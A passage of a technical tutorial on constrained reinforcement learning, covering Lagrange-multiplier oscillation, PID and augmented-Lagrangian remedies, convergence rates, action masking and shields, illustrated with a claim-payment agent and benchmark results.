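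The measured cost is also noisy. In a batch of 100 claims, an agent that pays 25% of them makes five wrongful payments on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. With $\eta = 80$, this noise typically moves the multiplier by about 1.7 per update, even if the policy is already correct.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier can oscillate even without noise. Suppose the payment agent always finds the best policy for the current multiplier, and $\eta = 80$. When the multiplier is below 50, the agent pays every claim, which exceeds the budget by 0.15, so the multiplier rises by $80 \times 0.15 = 12$. When the multiplier is above 50, the agent pays none, and the multiplier falls by $80 \times 0.05 = 4$.

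The multiplier starts at 0 and rises in steps of 12 to 60. The agent then stops paying claims, and the multiplier falls in steps of 4 to 48. At 48 the agent pays every claim again, which raises the multiplier back to 60, and the cycle repeats.

The agent pays every claim in one round out of four and none in the other three. Its average payment rate is therefore 25%, which is the constrained optimum, but it doesn't follow the optimal policy in any round. If the designer stops training after a round with the multiplier at 48, the company gets an agent that pays every claim and incurs four times the permitted cost. If training stops after any other round, the company gets an agent that pays none.

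A smaller learning rate narrows the multiplier's cycle but doesn't fix the policy. With $\eta = 16$, the multiplier eventually cycles between 49.6 and 52, but the agent still pays every claim in one round out of four. It also pays every claim for the first 21 rounds, instead of the first five.

Trained agents usually change more gradually, so their costs rise and fall in waves. Stooke and colleagues observed that the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They explained this by comparing the multiplier to an integral controller, a device that responds to the sum of past errors. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the budget. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the budget.

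The payment example shows the same behaviour if the agent changes its payment probability $p$ gradually along the gradient of the Lagrangian. In continuous time, and ignoring the limits on $p$ and $\lambda$,

$$\dot p = 10 - 0.2\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \eta\,(0.2p - 0.05),$$

and differentiating the first equation gives

$$\ddot p = -0.04\,\eta\,(p - 0.25).$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so $p$ swings around 0.25 forever. Friction generally comes from curvature in the return and the cost, but both are straight lines in this example.

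### Average and last-iterate convergence

Many convergence proofs for these methods cover the average of all the policies produced during training. The argument for the cost takes one line. Each update raises the multiplier by at least $\eta(J_C(\pi_k) - d)$, so if it starts at zero, adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_T}{\eta\, T},$$

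where $\lambda_T$ is the multiplier after the last update. In the payment example with $\eta = 80$, the multiplier never exceeds 60, so after 100 rounds the average cost is at most 0.0075 above the budget.

To obtain this average, the designer must use a mixture policy, which means saving every policy and drawing one at random for each episode. Averaging the action probabilities in each state does not always work, because in cases like the two-door problem the averaged policy earns less reward than the mixture.

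*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects that mixtures need a lot of memory and satisfy the constraint only on average over the random draw of a policy. A company that drew one policy from the payment cycle and kept it would have a 25% chance of deploying an agent that pays everyone. In practice, designers usually deploy the final policy, which the guarantee for the average does not cover.

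Last-iterate convergence means that the final policy itself approaches the constrained optimum. Lu and colleagues illustrate this on a constrained problem with one state and two actions, like the payment example. A standard primal-dual method, which updates the policy and multiplier in turn, kept oscillating, while their method converged to the best return possible without violating the constraint.

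### PID control

Stooke and colleagues keep the Lagrangian and change only how the algorithm computes the multiplier. They use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which engineers use widely to hold a measured quantity at a target:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\, \partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta = \hat J_C - d$ is the current excess cost, $I$ is the sum of past excesses, kept at zero or above, and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. When $K_P = K_D = 0$, this is essentially the ordinary update with $\eta = K_I$.

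The proportional term responds immediately when the cost changes. In the gradual version of the payment example, it adds friction to the spring:

$$\ddot p = -0.04\,K_I\,(p - 0.25) - 0.04\,K_P\,\dot p,$$

so the swings die out and $p$ settles at 0.25. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is still approaching the budget. Neither term would help an agent that always jumps to the exact best policy, because every multiplier other than 50 makes it pay either everyone or nobody.

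Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged "Doggo" with 12 joints. They earn reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incur costs for touching hazards. On a Doggo button task, the ordinary update with $K_I = 0.01$ produced large oscillations in cost. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 1$ damped them at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 per 1,000-step episode.

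On a Doggo goal task with a budget of 50, a faster ordinary update also removed the oscillations but lowered reward, probably because the multiplier jumped between extremes and the agent alternated between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. With a proportional term, returns stayed high over a much wider range of $K_I$.

The controller still has to be tuned to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes the right multiplier 10 times larger. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, which made training nearly identical over a hundredfold range of reward scales.

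### Regularised and augmented Lagrangians

Other remedies change the objective so that it has a single solution for the algorithm to settle on. One method adds a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The payment agent's best response to a multiplier is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10 - 0.2\lambda)/\tau}},$$

which falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises instead of jumping from 1 to 0. With $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 80$, the multiplier settles at about 55.5 and the agent pays 25% of claims in every round. If $\tau$ is below 0.3, however, the response is so steep that the oscillation returns at this learning rate. Larger values have a drawback too, because the bonus also encourages random choices in states where the best policy would make none.

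Montenegro and colleagues instead subtract $\tfrac{\omega}{2}\lambda^2$ in the part of the problem that chooses the multiplier. For a given policy, the multiplier then has a single best value,

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\omega}\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

This formula gives a positive multiplier only if the policy exceeds the budget, so a small violation remains. The payment agent needs a multiplier of 50, so its cost ends up $50\omega$ above the budget. With $\omega = 0.0001$, it pays 27.5% of claims, at a cost of 0.055. The designer can compensate by reducing $\omega$ or setting a slightly tighter budget.

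The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty for exceeding the budget, with a coefficient $\kappa$:

$$L_\kappa(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\kappa}\Big[\max\big(0,\, \lambda + \kappa\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big].$$

The algorithm maximises this objective over policies and then sets $\lambda$ to $\max(0, \lambda + \kappa(J_C - d))$. The updated multiplier already applies while the agent is choosing its policy, so extra cost raises the penalty per unit of cost immediately and not only in the next round. At $\lambda = 50$, the payment agent's only best response is to pay 25% of claims.

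The table compares the three updates, starting from $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta$ or $\kappa$ equal to 80. Each entry is the share of claims the agent pays in that round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy bonus, $\tau = 1$ | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 65% | 34% | 28% | 26% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37.5% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

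Both remedies stop the cycle, but the agent still exceeds its budget in the early rounds. Starting with a higher multiplier would avoid some of these violations, if the designer knew roughly what value it should have. A larger $\kappa$ would also shorten this phase, but Lu and colleagues warn that too large a coefficient makes the optimisation ill-conditioned, and so hard to solve with gradient methods.

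### How fast the final policy converges

Theorems on last-iterate convergence bound the computation a method needs for its final policy to come within $\epsilon$ of the best return and exceed the budget by at most $\epsilon$. The following rates are for problems with finitely many states and actions. They are measured in policy-gradient evaluations and omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Evaluations | Every state must be a possible start |
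|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian (Lu and colleagues) | $1/\epsilon^6$ | Yes |
| Entropy bonus, one policy step per multiplier update (Lu and colleagues) | $1/\epsilon^5$ | No |
| The same, starting from an accurately trained policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | No |
| Entropy bonus, policy trained almost fully before each multiplier update | $1/\epsilon^2$ | No |

Halving $\epsilon$ takes about 64 times as many evaluations with the augmented Lagrangian and about 11 times as many with the method that has the $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ rate. Lu and colleagues prove a rate of $1/\epsilon^{2 + 3/2^K}$ when the algorithm takes $K$ policy steps per multiplier update, again starting from an accurately trained policy. The exponent falls from 3.5 with one step to 2.375 with three, so most of the benefit comes from the first few steps.

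The condition on starting states is often unrealistic. For example, a robot that always starts at its charging station doesn't meet it. Removing this condition is one of the main advances in the later paper by Lu and colleagues. The rates also don't count the episodes an agent would need to estimate each gradient from experience.

For large problems, Lu and colleagues prove the $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ rate for log-linear policies, which apply a softmax to a weighted sum of state and action features. The proof requires features that keep the approximation error on the order of $\epsilon^4$, which is 0.0001 when $\epsilon = 0.1$.

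Montenegro and colleagues cover continuous states and actions, but they assume gradient domination, which roughly means that the gradient is small only near an optimum. The softmax payment agent doesn't satisfy the strict form of this assumption, because its gradient can also be small far from an optimum. None of these rates applies to an ordinary neural network trained with PPO-Lagrangian.

### One multiplier for each state

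A single multiplier limits only the average cost over all starting states. A state-wise constraint limits the cost from each state $x$, for example by requiring $F^\pi(x) \le 0$, where $F^\pi(x)$ is the discounted total cost when starting from $x$. Each state then needs its own multiplier $\lambda(x)$, and with continuous states a neural network has to compute these multipliers.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why networks that output a Lagrange multiplier for each state are hard to train. A gradient step that raises the multiplier in one dangerous state also changes it in nearby safe states. When the policy changes and the agent visits different states, further training can also erase penalties that are still needed.

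Their method, ALaM, computes a target for each state it samples,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda(x) + \kappa\, F^\pi(x)\big),$$

and trains the network to predict it, as in ordinary supervised learning. The policy maximises an augmented Lagrangian with the same coefficient $\kappa$. The network is updated only once every 200 policy steps, so that the policy has time to respond to the current multipliers.

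They prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the resulting policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, that the algorithm fully solves each policy problem, that the return is concave in the policy, and that the cost is convex in it. The two-door problem violates the concavity assumption. For constraints on the average cost, researchers avoid this difficulty by working with occupancy measures, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues say this approach is hard to extend to infinitely many multipliers.

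A limit of zero creates the same problem as a zero budget, because the targets never fall below the current multipliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues relax the limit to 0.1 in their experiments to avoid overly cautious policies. This also lets the multipliers decrease, but the agent no longer has to avoid every violation.

### Trust regions and pre-emptive penalties

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) does not carry a multiplier from one iteration to the next. It approximately solves a small constrained problem at each update:

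$$\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi \quad & \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \\
\text{subject to} \quad & J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \\
& \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.
\end{aligned}$$

The expectations use states that the current policy $\pi_k$ visits and actions that the new policy $\pi$ would choose. The last line defines a trust region by limiting the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities change. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the estimates of return and cost match the true values and gradients at $\pi_k$ but become less reliable as $\pi$ moves away from it.

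In the payment example, the cost estimate is exact. With $\delta = 0.01$, an agent that pays 10% of claims moves to about 14.5%, then 19.7%, then 25%, and stops there. It never exceeds the budget because the cost limit applies directly to each update, rather than through a penalty that has to build up.

With many states, the estimate can be wrong. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bounds the resulting error by

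$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is useful only when $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07.

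CPO also needs a way to recover if the current policy is already over budget. *CSPO* (2026) describes a successor, C-TRPO, that measures the distance between policies so that moves towards the budget limit count as larger, which makes the agent more cautious near the limit. If the policy becomes unsafe, C-TRPO ignores reward and updates it only to reduce cost.

Designers can also penalize the agent before it reaches the cost limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a barrier penalty to the objective. If $g = J_C - d$ is the excess cost, the penalty is $-\tfrac{1}{h}\log(-g)$ until $g$ reaches $-1/h^2$, rising more steeply as the agent nears the limit. Beyond that point, the penalty continues as a straight line with slope $h$, so the gradient stays finite.

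With $h = 100$, the payment agent pays 24.9% of claims and keeps its cost just below the budget, at 0.0498. It loses only 0.01 of return, which equals the bound of $1/h$ that Yang and colleagues prove for one constraint, leaving aside their exploration bonus. But the penalty's slope never exceeds $h$. If $h = 40$, the penalty per unit of cost is always below the 50 needed to restrain the agent, so it pays every claim, as it would under a fixed penalty of 40. The designer therefore needs at least an upper estimate of the right multiplier to choose $h$.

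### Results on benchmark tasks

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared these approaches on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They trained each method for four million steps with five random seeds. Most methods built on the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, so differences in their results mainly reflect how they handle the constraint.

The ordinary multiplier and multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control and an augmented Lagrangian with one multiplier reduced the oscillations, but often lowered the final return. CRPO and P3O, two methods that do not use a multiplier, had difficulty meeting the limit even on simple tasks. ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. Training ALaM's network by gradient ascent instead of regression increased the oscillations, which suggests that regression accounts for part of the improvement.

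*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control, another controller from engineering. This controller estimates how noise and policy changes affect the cost and adjusts the multiplier to cancel those effects. The method also lowers the target cost gradually from its starting level to the budget, so it allows some violations early in training.

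On OmniSafe's benchmark tasks, they report reductions of up to 74% in the number of violations during training, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost, at competitive reward. These are maximums, so typical reductions are probably smaller. They also derive a minimum setting for the controller that should reduce tuning, but a designer would have to estimate bounds on the disturbance to use it.

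Evidence on PID control itself is mixed. An older comparison, *Saute RL* (2022), found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. The table gives its results during training on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. TRPO is the trust-region method that CPO is based on.

| Method | Task result | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
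|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with an ordinary multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID had a lower mean cost than the ordinary multiplier, but a higher cost in its worst 1% of episodes. Sauté, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, reduced costs much more than either method. Part of the difference arises because Sauté is designed to keep every episode within the budget, whereas the multipliers are designed to limit only the average cost.

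## Action masking

An action mask makes a forbidden action impossible, while a Lagrange multiplier may only make it rare. Masks became common in game-playing agents, which often have a huge number of actions, most of them invalid at any given moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of a Dota 2 agent with 1,837,080 actions, including purchases that are invalid without enough gold.

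### From logits to a masked policy

A policy network outputs one number for each action, called a logit. With a mask, the agent chooses an action in four steps:

1. Compute the logit $l_a$ of every action $a$.
2. Replace the logit of each forbidden action with minus infinity.
3. Apply the softmax function.
4. Sample from the resulting probabilities.

If $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the permitted action set in state $s$, the masked policy is

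$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_a}}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}(s)} e^{l_b}} \quad \text{for } a \in \mathcal{A}(s),$$

and zero for every other action. Suppose the payment agent's logits are 0 for refusing, 1 for proposing and 3 for paying at once, and the company forbids payment without review.

| Action | Logit | Probability without mask | Masked logit | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
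| Refuse | 0 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.269 |
| Propose | 1 | 0.114 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Pay at once | 3 | 0.844 | $-\infty$ | 0 |

The agent is still 2.7 times as likely to propose a payment as to refuse it, because the mask multiplies the remaining probabilities by the same factor.

The mask works before any training. The reviewer approves 10% of wrongful claims, so two in every hundred proposals lead to a wrongful payment. The mask therefore lowers the expected cost per claim from 0.17 to about 0.015.

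Programmers usually replace minus infinity with a large negative number such as $-10^8$. Its exponential is too small for a computer to represent, so the probability rounds to exactly zero. A less negative value can leave a small risk. With a masked logit of −20, for example, the agent would still pay immediately on about one claim in 1.8 billion.

### The gradient under a mask

The mask depends on the state but not on the policy's parameters $\theta$. The masked policy is therefore an ordinary differentiable policy, and Huang and Ontañón prove that the usual policy-gradient formula applies to it. If the agent samples a permitted action $a$, then

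$$\log \pi'(a \mid s) = l_a - \log \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}(s)} e^{l_b},$$

and the derivative with respect to the logit of action $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi'(a \mid s)}{\partial l_i} =
\begin{cases}
1 - \pi'(i \mid s) & \text{if } i = a, \\
-\pi'(i \mid s) & \text{if } i \text{ is another permitted action}, \\
0 & \text{if } i \text{ is forbidden}.
\end{cases}$$

The last line is zero because the logits of forbidden actions do not appear in $\log \pi'$. If the payment agent proposes a payment, the derivatives with respect to the logits for refusing, proposing and paying immediately are −0.269, 0.269 and 0. Without the mask, they would be −0.042, 0.886 and −0.844.

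In a neural network, the logit of a forbidden action can still change, because all the logits depend on the same hidden layers. But these changes are side effects of training on other actions, so they don't reflect whether the forbidden action is good or bad.

A common programming error is to sample from the masked policy but compute the update with the unmasked probabilities. If every action earns the same return, a correct policy gradient averages to zero. With this error, the average gradient for the logit of action $i$ is the return times $\pi'(i \mid s) - \pi(i \mid s)$, which gives 0.227, 0.617 and −0.844 times the return for the three actions. The update therefore lowers the logit for paying at once when returns are positive and raises it when they are negative, even though the agent has never tried that action. Using advantages instead of returns would cancel this error on average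 if the critic were exact, but a trained critic rarely is.

PPO can also fail if the program records masked probabilities during sampling and compares them with unmasked ones during the update. The probability ratio for a proposed payment then starts at $0.114/0.731 = 0.156$ instead of 1. PPO's clipping removes the gradient when the ratio is below 0.8 and the advantage is negative, so the agent cannot learn from proposals that turn out badly. The program can avoid both errors by storing the mask with each step and applying it again during the update.

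### Masks in Q-learning and with continuous actions

In Q-learning, the mask applies in three places. The agent explores only among permitted actions, and its greedy choice is the permitted action with the highest value. The learning target must also use only the permitted actions in the next state:

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s_{t+1})} Q(s_{t+1}, a').$$

In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) give an example of what happens when the mask is missing from the Q-learning target. An agent chooses between two branches. The first leads to a reward of 3 through an unsafe state or a reward of 1 by a safe route, and the second leads safely to a reward of 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the first branch at 3. If the mask is applied only when the agent acts, the agent enters that branch, cannot take the unsafe route and receives 1. If the mask is also applied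 in the target, the first branch is valued at 1, so the agent takes the second and receives 2.

The masked target needed fewer samples to find the best policy than Q-learning with an infinitely negative reward for entering an unsafe state. The reduction was 25% with one distracting branch and up to 90% with ten.

With continuous actions, the agent has no list of logits to mask. Krasowski and colleagues instead rescale the whole action range to fit the permitted range. If an action $a$ lies between $u$ and $v$, and the permitted range is from $u'$ to $v'$, the executed action is

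$$\tilde a = u' + (a - u)\,\frac{v' - u'}{v - u}.$$

Suppose a car can steer between −30 and 30 degrees but is currently allowed to steer only between −10 and 10. A choice of 15 degrees is then scaled to 5 degrees. The learning update still uses 15, because the policy sampled that action.

This formula requires the full and permitted ranges to be boxes with the same centre. If the car may steer from −30 to 10 degrees, the designer has to shrink the permitted range to −10 to 10 and lose half the safe actions. In tests on a simulated quadrotor, masking never violated the safety limits, but it earned less reward on average than replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones.

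### Masks compared with penalties

The main alternative to a mask is penalising invalid actions. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) object in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that penalties mix whether an action is allowed, which is fixed, with a noisy reward signal.

Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned a reward of 1 each time a worker harvested a resource or brought one back to base. Every action had eight components, including the map square of the unit to command. Usually only two squares held a unit that the agent could command, so a randomly chosen square was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only about 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

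The agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, using four random seeds. Some had masks on the choice of unit to command and target to attack. Others received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table shows average returns, including those of agents trained with masks and then tested without them.

| Map | With mask | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training |
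|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Masked agents received their first reward within about 400 steps on every map. On the larger maps, penalised agents also found a reward within the first 3.5% of training, but went on to earn almost nothing. Most of those with a nonzero penalty had nearly stopped choosing invalid units, so they had learned to avoid the penalty without learning the task. On the smallest map, the return was 40 with a penalty of 0.01 and zero with a penalty of 1.

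Masked training still took longer on larger maps. Agents reached a return of 40 after 8.7% of training on the smallest map and 18.4% on the largest. Leaving the mask out of the update, a common error, raised the figure for the largest map to 49% and made the policy change much more sharply between updates. But it also produced the highest return on the smallest map, 59.6, because the agent learned to cross the map for more resources.

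The comparison favours masks partly because the masked agents were given information that the others had to discover. Invalid actions do no harm in this game, so the results measure learning speed, not safety.

### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why unmasked training can fail even when valid actions would earn a reward. For example, when an agent walks down a corridor towards a staircase, the action "descend" is invalid throughout the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. Because the same network weights determine the policy in every state, this can also lower the probability of descending at the staircase before the agent has ever reached it.

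For the proof, they assume logits of the form $l_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is a fixed vector of features of the state and $w_a$ holds the weights for action $a$. With learning rate $\alpha$, one expected policy-gradient step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_a = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\, \phi(s)\big].$$

If $a$ is invalid in every visited state, and some valid action is always better, its advantage $A(s,a)$ is negative in all of them. At an unvisited state $s^*$ where $a$ is valid, step $k$ then lowers the logit by

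$$\kappa_k = \alpha\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi_k(a \mid s)\, |A_k(s,a)|\, \phi(s)\big].$$

This is positive when the features of $s^*$ overlap with the weighted average of the features of visited states. The updates to all the logits sum to zero, so the softmax denominator at $s^*$ cannot fall below its starting value. With $n$ actions that start out equally likely, it follows that

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \kappa_k.$$

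The bound is exponential only in $K_T$, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps. Each $\kappa_k$ contains the action's current probability in visited states, so suppression slows as the action becomes rarer. If every state has the same features and the advantage is constant, the probability eventually falls roughly in proportion to $1/T$, much slower than exponential decay. A penalty for invalid actions makes their advantage more negative, so it should speed up the suppression. This may be one reason the largest penalty did so badly in µRTS.

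An entropy bonus with weight $\tau$ sets a lower limit of $\exp\!\big(-r_{\max}/(\tau(1-\gamma))\big)$ on the probability, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is too small to offer practical protection.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the theory in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In a MiniHack maze with 11 actions, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With masks, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

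The unmasked agents eventually made up much of the difference. With the strongest network, the final return in Craftax was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent did slightly better, at 19.2 against 18.9. Suppression therefore mainly slowed learning in these tests. It could do more harm if training ended before the agent reached the states where the action is valid.

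### What happens when the mask is removed

A mask keeps an agent from taking forbidden actions, but it doesn't train the policy to avoid them. Suppose the payment agent starts with logits of 0 for refusing a claim, 1 for proposing payment and 3 for paying at once. It then trains with paying at once masked until it proposes payment on 99% of claims. If training adjusts each logit directly, the logit for refusing falls to −1.8, the logit for proposing rises to 2.8 and the logit for paying at once stays at 3. If an engineer then removes the mask, the agent pays 55% of claims without review.

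The µRTS agents also performed worse without their masks. On the largest map, the return fell from 40 to 17.4, and the agents chose an invalid unit about 150 times per game. They still did better than the penalised agents on the three larger maps, so they had learned something useful about the task.

The drop was much larger in Craftax, where agents trained only with masks scored −0.9 when the masks were removed. The game subtracts 0.1 for each health point lost, so this score is equivalent to losing nine health points and achieving nothing. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the network's features remained very similar whether an action was valid or invalid in a given state. The masks had already excluded the invalid actions, so training did not push the network to distinguish these states.

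### Learning the mask

If the true mask will not be available after training, the designer can train a classifier to predict it. Zabounidis and colleagues gave the network an extra output for each action to predict whether that action is valid. They trained these outputs on the true masks and gave more weight to errors that would change the policy most. In Craftax, their strongest agent scored 48.8 with the true masks and 43.2 with the predicted ones.

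The reported 2% drop in return from using predicted masks compares 43.2 with the unmasked agent's 43.9. For the same agent, replacing the true masks with predictions lowered the return by about 11%. The classifier was 99% accurate, but with 43 actions, a 1% error rate would mean about one wrong mask entry in every two or three states. That might be acceptable in a game where invalid actions do nothing, but not in a payment system.

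*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) starts from written rules instead of complete masks. In its Sudoku task, for example, an agent may place a number only if that number isn't already in the same row or column. In one version, the agent sees only images of handwritten digits, so the program has to recognise the numbers before it can apply the rule.

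One method uses a neural network and a logical circuit to estimate which facts about the board are true. The circuit gives zero probability to impossible boards, such as one with two numbers in the same cell. The method then takes the most likely board, checks the rule for each action and masks the actions that fail. After each move, it receives a label for whether the move broke a constraint, which it uses to improve the network.

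The table gives the final reward and the percentage of training episodes with at least one violation for three of the 16 tasks.

| Task | Learned mask: reward | Learned mask: violations | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 Sudoku | 2.7 | 4.3% | −5.3 | 100% |
| Placing ten chess queens | 1.0 | 1.5% | −1.0 | 100% |
| 5×5 Sudoku from images | 0.8 | 2.5% | −2.5 | 100% |

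With learned masks, the violation rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1% across all 16 tasks. Much of the advantage over PPO-Lagrangian comes from the rules, which PPO-Lagrangian did not have. When Han and colleagues trained both methods on a single forbidden move, PPO-Lagrangian lowered the probability of that move only, while the learned mask lowered the probabilities of four related moves. Violations were more common early in training and never disappeared, so a learned mask does not enforce a hard constraint.

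An agent without rules or labelled examples has to learn the mask by trying actions. Reboul and colleagues study a setting where each attempt reveals exactly how far the action is from the boundary between valid and invalid actions, and an invalid attempt ends the episode. They prove that some invalid attempts are unavoidable. If only one of 20 doors is permitted and the agent doesn't know which, it loses an average of 9.5 episodes to invalid attempts before finding it.

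If an action's validity depends on $d$ independent features, the worst-case number of wasted episodes grows in proportion to $d$. An agent can reduce the reward it loses by testing doubtful actions near the end of an episode, when less reward remains. Such testing can be reasonable when an invalid attempt only wastes a simulation, but not when it sends money to the wrong person.

### When the guarantee holds

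A mask guarantees that the agent never takes a forbidden action, during training or afterwards, if three conditions hold.

Action masking assumes that the mask is correct. Krasowski and colleagues allow the safety check to reject some safe actions but never to accept an unsafe one. A mask that is too strict can reduce the agent's reward, and this is hard to notice because the agent never tries the wrongly excluded actions. The training data therefore contain no evidence that those actions would have earned more reward.

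The mask must cover every way the agent can cause the forbidden outcome. If the payment agent can also issue refunds, a mask on "pay at once" doesn't stop it from sending money without review. In µRTS, the masks covered only two of the eight parts of an action, so masked agents could still make invalid choices in the other parts.

**Masking requires at least one permitted action in every state.** If every action is masked with a logit of $-10^8$, softmax gives them all equal probability, and the agent picks a forbidden one at random. If the logits are minus infinity instead, softmax divides zero by zero and fails. The payment agent can always refuse, but a car travelling too fast towards a wall may have no safe action left. To prevent this, the mask must also block actions that would lead to such a state several steps later, as a shield does.

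Even when all three conditions hold, the mask guarantees only the rule it encodes. The masked payment agent never pays without review, but it still makes wrongful payments when the reviewer approves them by mistake. If the reviewer approved half of all wrongful claims, an agent that always proposed payment would incur a cost of 0.1 per claim, twice the budget.

A mask also cannot enforce an average limit by itself. In the two-action payment example, it can only forbid or permit payment, so it cannot limit the agent to paying 25% of claims. A designer who needs limits on both individual actions and averages can train the masked policy with a Lagrange multiplier.

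## Shields, replacement and projection

A shield accounts for more future steps than a simple action mask, blocking any action after which a violation could become unavoidable. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute a shield before training starts from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

### Computing a shield

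In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a hot-water tank and must learn to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every step, and $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ means that it holds at the next step. The tank's rule includes $\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0)$, $\mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100)$ and

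$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \to (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big),$$

which says that a valve that has just closed must stay closed for two more seconds. A similar formula covers opening. The method handles only safety rules, which are rules whose violations happen at a definite moment and cannot be undone later. "The tank never overflows" is a safety rule. "The tank eventually fills" is not, because however long it has stayed half empty, it might still fill.

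A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the observations and actions one step at a time. The automaton's state records the history needed to check the rule, such as how long ago the valve last moved. If the sequence breaks the rule, the automaton enters an error state.

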